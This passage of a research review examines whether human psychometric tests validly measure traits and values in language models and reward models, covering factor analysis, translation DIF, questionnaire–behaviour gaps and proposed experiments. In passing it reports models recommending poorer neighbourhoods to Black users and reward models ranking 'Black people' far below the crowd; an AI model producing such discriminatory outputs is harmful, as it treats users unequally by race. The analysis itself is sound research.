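An exploratory analysis, which doesn't fix the structure in advance, found mostly sensible factors in people, but in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. One would expect this from the response bias that Meyer and colleagues later measured.

Peereboom and colleagues also show how simple averages can hide the problem. In people, honesty and humility correlate negatively with dark traits such as sadistic cruelty, with correlations from −0.33 to −0.57. In GPT-4 the correlations were weaker, around −0.23, but many researchers would still accept them as evidence of validity. But factor analysis found no coherent traits behind them. In GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +0.40, so runs that scored higher on honesty also tended to score higher on cruelty.

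### Newer models and other respondents

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models by having them answer as real Lithuanian employees, given details such as age and role. They compared loadings with Tucker's *φ*:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,\lambda'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \,\sum_i \lambda_i'^2}}$$

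A *φ* of 1 means the two sets of loadings are proportional. High values are easy to get when all the loadings are positive. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in people and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in a model give a *φ* of 0.86, although the order is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore also calculated *φ* after shuffling the items. On a work-engagement questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models had a *φ* no higher than the shuffled items did.

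The other 27 did better, so language models can reproduce a human factor structure. But a Gaussian copula, a statistical technique that reproduces the correlations in a data set, scored 0.82 on the study's overall measure of similarity to people, against 0.81 for the best language model. Because the copula has no traits, reproducing human correlations is weak evidence that a language model has them.

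In all these studies, the respondents are repeated runs or characters played by a single model. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and counted each model as one respondent. One dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the next for 12.0%. The main dimension spanned questionnaires on personality, empathy, mindfulness and other subjects. It partly reflected how readily a model claims feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers were.

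Because the researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score, they could have missed finer distinctions that resemble human traits. Still, the results concern differences between models, as does the claim about Llama and Gemma. They suggest that models may differ mainly in a way that none of the questionnaires was written to measure. Reward models could likewise differ mainly in how highly they score pleasant words in general. Even models from the same developer could be far apart on the main dimension, where GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50.

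### DIF when a benchmark changes language

The largest DIF study with AI models as respondents seems to be *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026). The researchers gave about 100 language models a school mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark in several languages to see whether particular questions became harder or easier in translation, after allowing for some languages being harder overall.

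They chose as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. They used these to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then tested the remaining questions. On the mathematics benchmark, 48.3% of the tested questions showed significant DIF relative to English, ranging from 34% to 63% by language. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the average was 31.8%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

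Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, which corresponds roughly to the intercept in the factor model. They couldn't test discrimination, the counterpart of a loading, because it was too unstable across languages to provide any anchors. On the mathematics benchmark, agreement between languages (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. If value words behave similarly, establishing metric invariance could be harder than measuring the size of a gap on a single word.

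The study does not bear directly on values, because its questions have correct answers and its groups are languages, with the same models answering in each. Question difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in business, the humanities and social science, which is a reason to expect value words to be no more consistent than mathematics questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which translating a questionnaire item changed language models' scores by 5% to 20%.

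### Who the respondents are

No published study seems to have tested reward models for measurement invariance or DIF. The nearest work is probably *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies a psychometric model to the grading of a language model's answers. It treats each grading criterion as an item with its own difficulty and discrimination, and each answer as a respondent, so it measures the quality of the answers rather than the leaning of whatever scores them.

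One obstacle is the small number of reward models. The ten in the word-ranking study come from five developers and are built on only five base models, three from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family. Correlations calculated from *n* respondents contain at most *n* − 1 independent patterns, so correlations from four Gemma-based models contain at most three, however many words the models score. Three patterns are far too few to estimate loadings for dozens of words, let alone compare those loadings with another family's.

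Treating each prompt as a respondent would turn ten models and 54 prompts into 540 rows of data. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does something similar with chatbots, using personas as the respondents. But variation within one respondent can differ in structure from variation between respondents. People who type fast tend to make few mistakes, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, the scores for "family" and "friends" could rise together in every reward model whenever a prompt mentions home, even if the models that score "family" unusually high don't do the same for "friends". Human agency and communion summarize differences between people, so the comparable data are differences between reward models. Extra random seeds don't solve the problem either, because they mostly show how much training varies by chance.

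It is also unclear whether a reward model should be compared with a person or a group. Because it learns from many people's choices, it resembles the average of a group of raters more than it resembles any single rater. Differences between reward models might then correspond to differences between human groups, and group averages need not vary along the same dimensions as individuals.

### People and models, or one family and another

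Human trait dimensions can validly measure value leanings in reward models only if the measurement is invariant between people and reward models. Testing this would require a large sample of each and a task that both can do. People usually rate words on a five- or seven-point scale, while a reward model returns a number with no fixed range, so the intercepts and loadings for the two groups are in different units. Having both choose between the same two words under the same prompt would give them the same response options. Even then, if 75% of people choose "freedom", the figure reflects disagreement among them, whereas a single reward model's scores can imply a 75% probability of choosing it.

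The claim that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ in agency requires invariance only among base-model families, not between humans and reward models. This is much easier to test because all the respondents are reward models doing the same task. The word-list claim requires neither kind of invariance because it concerns only the observed scores.

### A feasible test across base models

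A study of base-model families could first define its population as the reward models that someone could train from small open base models on public preference data. The design below is a suggestion, not a published protocol.

The researchers would take two base models from each of three families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and train each on the same ten sets of about 13,000 preference pairs, producing one reward model per set and 60 in total. With Christian and colleagues' settings, the 60 runs together would take about ten times as many steps as one of their Skywork runs. Their training code is public.

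The ten sets should differ in content, because ten random samples from one source would produce reward models with too little variation in leaning to test anything. Some sets could include extra pairs in which the preferred response is the more agentic one, and others could include extra pairs in which it is the more communal one.

Each reward model would score perhaps 20 agency nouns, 20 communion nouns matched with them on pleasantness, and 200 neutral nouns, under many prompts. For word *w* and prompt *x*, the researchers would convert the raw score *r* to

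$$z_m(x,w) = \frac{r_m(x,w) - \bar r_m(x,\text{neutral})}{s_m(x,\text{neutral})}$$

where the bar and *s* denote the average and standard deviation of the neutral nouns' scores. This removes the prompt's constant and any stretch of the scale, and it lets agency and communion scores rise or fall independently. It does assume that the neutral nouns behave alike in all three families, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with a different set.

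Full responses would make better anchors than other words from the list. The researchers could write many pairs like the earlier two answers about a promotion in another city, which contain no listed words. A model's average preference across these pairs gives *M* in the regression. The researchers then wouldn't have to decide which words to trust from the word scores alone.

They could run the regression separately for each word and each pair of families. With 20 reward models per family and a residual standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a simple gap is √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32. The test would easily detect a gap like the 1.87 for "freedom" but not one of 0.2. The uncertainty would actually be larger, because the 20 models share two base models and so aren't independent. Adding base models would help more than adding preference sets. Testing 40 words at the 5% level would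 also produce about two false alarms for each pair of families, so they would need to correct for multiple tests, as Dhar and colleagues did.

Sixty models would still be too few for a full multi-group factor analysis of 40 words, which would probably take hundreds of models and a much shorter word list. Released reward models could serve as an outside check, since *RewardBench* (2024) lists some built on other base models, such as Pythia and DeBERTa. But released models differ in too many ways to replace the trained set.

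If a word's score hardly changes with the preference between full responses (*β₁* near zero), the word doesn't measure that leaning in reward models, and there is little point in testing it for DIF. If most words track the preference equally well in every family, and the full responses show the same gap between families as the words do, the case for a real difference in agency or communion is much stronger. If only "freedom", "independence" and "choice" differ after matching, researchers should describe the families as differing in how they score words for autonomy.

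## Agreement with human judgements and with behaviour

A word list could work the same way in every family of reward model and still poorly predict how those models score ordinary replies. To check, researchers need an outside criterion, a measure that doesn't depend on the test. When the test is of a person, they might use a friend's rating or a record of what the person does. They could check a reward model against a human ranking of the same words, or against the behaviour of a language model trained on its scores. Most of the evidence so far comes from language models that answer questionnaires, and it is mostly discouraging.

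### Prejudice tests and behaviour

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave three human questionnaires to 17 language models and compared the scores with what the models did when users asked for help.

| Questionnaire | Behaviour | What counts as a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | 48 reference letters for men and women | Wording that follows gender stereotypes |
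| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Housing advice to white and Black users in ten US cities | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advice on 227 everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the foundation, such as care or authority |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as theory predicts. Across models, sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, and respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. A researcher who looked only at these correlations would probably have concluded that the tests work.

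But the scores didn't predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations between test and behaviour were negative, ranging from weak to strong, and for the five moral foundations they were at best weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low score on the sexism test and the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models in this comparison. (Jung and colleagues left out one model that didn't follow the instructions.)

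These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 17 models. A correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.78, and one of −0.37 has an interval from about −0.72 to 0.13. Response bias could have produced some of the agreement between questionnaires, since a model that favours high numbers would score high on both authority and benevolent sexism. It would not produce the negative correlation between fairness and hostile sexism. The study gives good reason to doubt that the tests predict behaviour, but showing that they predict the opposite would take many more models.

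### Problems with the behavioural measures

A test can also fail to match behaviour because the measure of behaviour is bad. The reference letters matter most here, because Jung and colleagues scored them partly by counting agentic and communal words. For each of five word categories, they calculated an odds ratio for how much more often the words appeared in letters for the stereotypical sex, then averaged the five ratios. A score of 1 means no difference, and the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

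The printed list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". In English, "her" does the work of both "him" and "his", so letters about women will contain more listed words even when nothing else differs. Suppose a 400-word letter for a woman contains "her" 20 times, while the matching letter for a man contains "him" 4 times and "his" 16 times, and each has 10 other communal words. The woman's letter then has 30 communal words and the man's has 14, and the ratio is

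$$\frac{30/370}{14/386} \approx 2.24$$

If the other four categories show no difference, the average is still (2.24 + 4)/5, or about 1.25. Models that use more pronouns would get higher sexism scores, which adds noise to any comparison with a questionnaire. Even without this problem, the letters wouldn't measure a general leaning towards communion, because the score compares the sexes and a model that described everyone as warm and caring would score near 1.

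The housing task has a different confound, model size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and to Black users rose steadily with size, from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.21 for the 72-billion one, on an index that combines income, rent, unemployment and similar figures. The smallest Gemma model had a gap of 0.01. Larger models probably know more about which Chicago neighbourhoods are white and which are Black, and a model can't steer users by race without that knowledge. If larger models also give more acceptable answers to a racism questionnaire, size alone could make the correlation negative. The recommendations are discriminatory even if size explains the correlation.

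Some of the dilemmas are doubtful too. In one, a normally gentle dog has seriously injured a neighbour's child, and only advice to put the dog down counts as care. Someone could just as well advise sparing the dog out of care for it.

### Values in replies to everyday questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a criterion closer to what a reward model does. The study took 104 real questions, some put to chatbots and some to advice columns or Reddit, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also filled in questionnaires on values and personality. A reply was tagged with a value if people who scored higher on that value also rated the reply as more similar to their own thinking (a correlation of at least 0.30). Song and colleagues then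 calculated how probable each reply was under each of eight open language models.

For each model, they ranked ten values, such as benevolence, power and achievement, first by questionnaire score and then by the probability of the tagged replies. They did the same for the Big Five. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
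| Reply probabilities with long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities with short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between models. Reply probabilities correlated 0.72 with the long values questionnaire for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, but −0.08 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

In people, questionnaire scores carry over to realistic replies, at least to some extent. Song and colleagues split the 681 raters into five groups, worked out from four groups which replies go with which values, and tested this on the fifth. The people in the fifth group identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles (*p* = 0.001). This makes it harder to dismiss the weak agreement in the models by saying that questionnaires and replies measure different things. Most studies of language models lack this comparison.

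### Items that give themselves away

Song and colleagues think the questionnaires look coherent because a model can tell what each item is about. They showed seven of the models an item and a definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored accuracy with *F*₁, which combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The averages were 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. Only about one in eighteen pairings of a reply and a value is a true match, so the models did no better on the values than if they had answered "yes" every time, which would score about 0.10.

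The researchers then rewrote the items to hide the cue. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers on the original 44-item personality questionnaire, but 24% on the rewritten version. The drop on the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

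Every word on a list of communion words is a cue to communion. A reward model can score "love", "family" and "friendship" alike because they are obviously the same kind of word, even though it isn't trying to present itself well. That consistency is weak evidence about how it will score a reply whose communal content is in its practical advice.

### A flaw in the comparison

Song and colleagues' scoring method makes their result less certain. For each value, they averaged the log probabilities of the tagged replies across questions, without adjusting for differences between the questions. This matters because long or unusual replies have low probabilities, and different values are tagged on different questions. Suppose replies to one question have log probabilities of about −60, and the only power reply is among them, at −70. Replies to another question have log probabilities of about −300,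 and the only benevolence reply is among them, at −290. Power then scores far higher than benevolence, even though the power reply is less probable than the other replies to its question and the benevolence reply is more probable than the others to its own.

As with reward scores, the remedy is to compare replies only within a question:

$$\text{score}'(c) = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s \in S_c}\left[\overline{\log P}_{c,s} - \overline{\log P}_{s}\right]$$

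Here *S_c* is the set of questions with at least one reply tagged with value *c*. The first term in brackets is the average for those tagged replies, and the second is the average for all five replies to the same question. In the example, benevolence scores +10 and power −10. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with log probabilities divided by length, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. Dividing by length removes much of the effect of length, but not the effect of some questions having more predictable replies.

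Two of their other results largely avoid the problem, because they compare the same replies before and after a change. When developers' instruction tuning changed a model's values on the questionnaire, the reply probabilities changed in unrelated directions (average cosine similarity −0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When the researchers told models to answer as, say, an old person or a left-wing person, the questionnaire answers shifted in the way real survey groups differ (average similarity 0.60 on the long questionnaire), but the reply probabilities did not (−0.03). These results are better evidence than the headline correlations that a model's questionnaire answers and its replies can indicate different values.

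### Situational tests and agents

Tests built on realistic situations may do better. For *Measure what Matters* (2025), Yost, Jain and colleagues wrote police scenarios, each with six reasonable courses of action, one per HEXACO personality trait. Language models, mainly a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, answered as invented police officers. Their trait scores predicted performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and EmoBench, which tests emotional understanding. The scores tracked these benchmarks more closely than HEXACO-style prompting did.

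This is the most favourable result among these studies, but it is limited. The scores describe characters that a model plays, so they don't show that models differ from one another in their ordinary state. TruthfulQA and EmoBench are also tests, and a character who does well on them may just be one the model plays more competently. The format also makes traits compete, since choosing the conscientious action means rejecting the agreeable one. Yost and colleagues interpret the traits as stable behavioural tendencies and reject the idea that they are human personality.

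Models' apparent values change again when they act as agents. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *Agent-ValueBench*, a set of 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to use software tools and can't fully satisfy both of two conflicting values. For four models, including GPT-5.4, they compared the agents' actions with multiple-choice answers to the same items, and the two value profiles differed strikingly. The program that runs the agent also affected the results.

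Dong and colleagues' results for 14 models also show that an auditor could call the same agents highly communal or hardly communal, depending on the list of values used. Care or loyalty usually ranked first among a set of moral foundations, but benevolence (concern for the people close to you) was typically in the bottom three of ten basic human values. These results don't contradict each other, because each ranking depends on which values are compared. The rankings also depend on the judgement of a language model, which scored the actions using rubrics that psychologists had checked.

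### A crowd's ranking of everything

Christian and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human opinion more directly, though not on agency and communion. They used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia entries, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and asks which they rank higher. The site calculates a ranking of about 7,500 things from 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 people. The researchers had the ten reward models score the same things as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

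The reward models agreed only moderately with the crowd. Kendall's *τ* is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the crowd (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the crowd put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%.

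Part of the gap comes from the question, "Which do you rank higher?", which could mean better, more important or more interesting. The crowd put "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, which looks like a judgement of importance, while the models on average put both around 320th. People also saw pictures. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and some entries had only six comparisons. It would help to know how well two halves of the crowd agree, because no reward model can be expected to match a noisy ranking more closely than the halves match each other.

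Other differences are harder to explain this way. The crowd ranked "Black people" around 200th, and the models on average ranked it 6,591st. "Sex" fell from about 70th to about 2,020th. The models may have ranked both terms lower because such terms often appear in rejected responses.

The highest-ranked entries don't divide by base model. Five reward models rank "Unconditional love" first. The paper names a different top entry for two of the four Gemma-based models ("Compassion" and "Imagination") and two of the six Llama-based ones ("Sports bra" and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*). At least three of the five models that rank "Unconditional love" first must therefore be Llama-based, although that family supposedly leans towards agency.

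The same data could test agency and communion properly. Raters would first judge how agentic and how communal each entry is, without seeing any rankings. For each reward model *m*, a researcher could then calculate

$$E_m = \overline{(h_i - q_{mi})}_{\text{communal}} - \overline{(h_i - q_{mi})}_{\text{agentic}}$$

where *h* is an entry's rank in the crowd's list and *q* is its rank in the model's, with 1 at the top. A positive *E* means that the model favours communal things over agentic ones more than the crowd does. A comparison of Gemma with Llama can't tell us which family is closer to people, or whether both lean the same way. This one could, subject to the problems with the question and the crowd.

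### Agreement with survey opinions

Elle compared seven reward models with the PRISM dataset and with answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. It turned each model's scores for the answer options into proportions, as described earlier, and measured how closely these agreed with the proportions of people who chose each option, on a scale from 0 to 1. It did this for people overall and for 60 demographic groups.

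How closely a reward model agreed with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the models tended to agree better with the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys. The order of groups was very consistent across models for income (0.91) but hardly consistent for citizenship (0.05). The models agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

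The differences between models may have little to do with opinions. Converting scores into proportions makes the result depend on how far apart the scores are, and reward models use very different scales. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four ordered options. The scores below are invented, and agreement is measured with the distance that Elle applies to ordered answers.

| Scores for the four options | Order compared with people's | Resulting proportions | Agreement |
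|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Same | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.87 |
| 9, 6, 3, 0 | Same | 95%, 5%, 0%, 0% | 0.68 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Reversed | 21%, 24%, 26%, 29% | 0.79 |

The model that ranks the options in exactly the wrong order agrees better with people than the second model, which ranks them correctly. This is because the first model's scores are so close together that its proportions are nearly even, and such proportions are never very far from anyone's.

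This may also partly explain why the order of groups is stable. If several reward models produce nearly even proportions, groups whose members are themselves divided will look closest to all of them. Consistent with this, groups with more extreme political views ranked worse. Elle could check by measuring how close each group is to an even split and testing whether the order holds after controlling for it.

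Opinions on government or science are mostly not about agency or communion. Some survey questions on personal relationships may be, but Elle doesn't group them by these dimensions. The audit does show that a test of the two dimensions against human judgements needs to specify whose judgements. Most of the data are from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models could differ.

### Socially desirable preferences

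In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) benchmarked reward models on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning. They turned existing datasets into pairs of responses and checked which response a reward model scored higher. Where the dataset had a correct answer, one response in the pair was more socially desirable than the other. They tested five public reward models and two language models standing in for reward models. No model was best in every domain, and the models often scored the less desirable response higher.

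They also found a trade-off in which models that avoided biased answers more strongly could be less sensitive to context. In an example from one of the datasets in Elle's audit, a Christian and a Muslim man both run from a bombing, and the passage adds that the Christian confessed. A reward model that prefers "unknown" avoids a stereotype but ignores the confession. A test of communion needs similar cases. If a user has already said they have no ties to their home town, a model that still prefers the reply about friends and parents is responding to the topic rather than to the user's needs.

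The benchmark measures whether a model's preferences are acceptable, whereas agency and communion describe what it prefers. Both replies in the promotion example are acceptable, so a model could pass every test and still lean heavily either way. The results for the five main models also cannot show whether Gemma and Llama differ, because three of the five are built from Llama and none from Gemma. Two of them, Skywork's Llama-based model and ArmoRM, are also among the ten in the word-ranking study. The wider pool of 27 models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested would be a useful starting point for comparing word rankings with preferences between longer responses.

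### From one word to a whole reply

None of these studies tests whether a reward model that ranks communion words higher also gives higher scores to communal replies. The relation could well be weak even if the leaning is real, because many other features affect the score of a full reply, including its length, accuracy and tone. Suppose being the more communal of two replies adds 0.3 to the score, while the rest of the score varies between replies with a standard deviation of 2. The more communal reply would then score higher only about 54% of the time. That difference would be hard to notice in one conversation but could matter over thousands.

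The 2025 paper's searches for high-scoring longer answers suggest the same thing. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the two highest-scoring answers for one Gemma-based model were garbled lines, and at least one of them was about the question being debatable. When an answer is long enough to hedge, hedging may affect its score as much as its topic does.

The replies that Song and colleagues used would make a good test, because human raters have already linked them to benevolence, power and achievement. A researcher could have reward models score all 520 replies, compare each with the others under the same question, and calculate how strongly each model favours benevolence over power and achievement. The researcher would then correlate this with the models' word rankings. (The tags show which people identify with a reply, so separate ratings of how communal each one is would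 help.)

Ten reward models are too few to estimate this correlation precisely. A correlation of 0.6 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With the 60 models proposed for the invariance test, the interval would be about 0.41 to 0.74. The researcher should also calculate the correlation within each base-model family. If Gemma-based models are higher on both measures, the overall correlation will be positive even if a high word score does not predict how a model scores replies among the Gemma-based models. In that case, the word list would be an indirect way of identifying the base model, which the developer usually knows already.

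### From scores to a trained language model

The practical worry is that a leaning in the reward model gets through to the language models people use. Christian and colleagues infer this partly from the words at the top of their rankings, as if training would push a language model towards those words. The inference leaves out what the language model would have written anyway. Under the standard formula for the best result of training, with a penalty of strength *β* for straying from the start,

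$$\frac{\pi_2(\text{freedom})}{\pi_2(\text{love})} = \frac{\pi_1(\text{freedom})}{\pi_1(\text{love})}\; e^{\,(r_{\text{freedom}} - r_{\text{love}})/\beta}$$

where *π*₁ is the model before training and *π*₂ the model after. In the Llama-based model that preferred "freedom", the difference in scores was 1.078. Suppose the language model starts out four times as likely to answer "love". With *β* = 1, it still prefers "love" after training, by 58% to 42%. With *β* = 0.5, it prefers "freedom" by 68% to 32%. The reward model is the same in both cases. A top-ranked word that the language model would produce once in a billion answers stays very rare even if training makes it fifty times as likely.

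People also seldom ask chatbots for one-word answers. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models gave the highest probabilities to common openings such as "The" and "A", so the reward model's top-scoring words could not simply be read from those probabilities. They note that a different prompt might have given clearer results.

A direct test has to separate the reward model's influence from the language model's own leaning. Developers often build both from the same family, so a communal Gemma chatbot trained against a Gemma-based reward model could owe its communal replies to either. One design, which none of these papers tried, would train a Gemma and a Llama language model against each of two reward models, one built from Gemma and one from Llama, with the same preference data for both. Let *Y* be the average communal content of the replies, with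 the language model as the first subscript and the reward model as the second. The effect of the reward model is

$$E = \frac{(Y_{GG} - Y_{GL}) + (Y_{LG} - Y_{LL})}{2}$$

Each bracket holds the language model fixed and changes only the reward model. Raters who don't know which model wrote a reply should judge how communal and how agentic it is, since counting listed words would bring back problems like the one with "her" and "his". The questions should be ordinary ones about work, family and plans. Researchers would also need to put the two reward models on the same scale, or compare language models that have moved equally far from their starting points. Otherwise, larger gaps between one reward model's scores would have the same effect as a weaker penalty.

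An *E* of zero would not be enough to show that the leaning doesn't reach the language models, because the penalty could have kept them from changing, as it did in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Drawing that conclusion would require runs with a weak penalty as well as a standard one.
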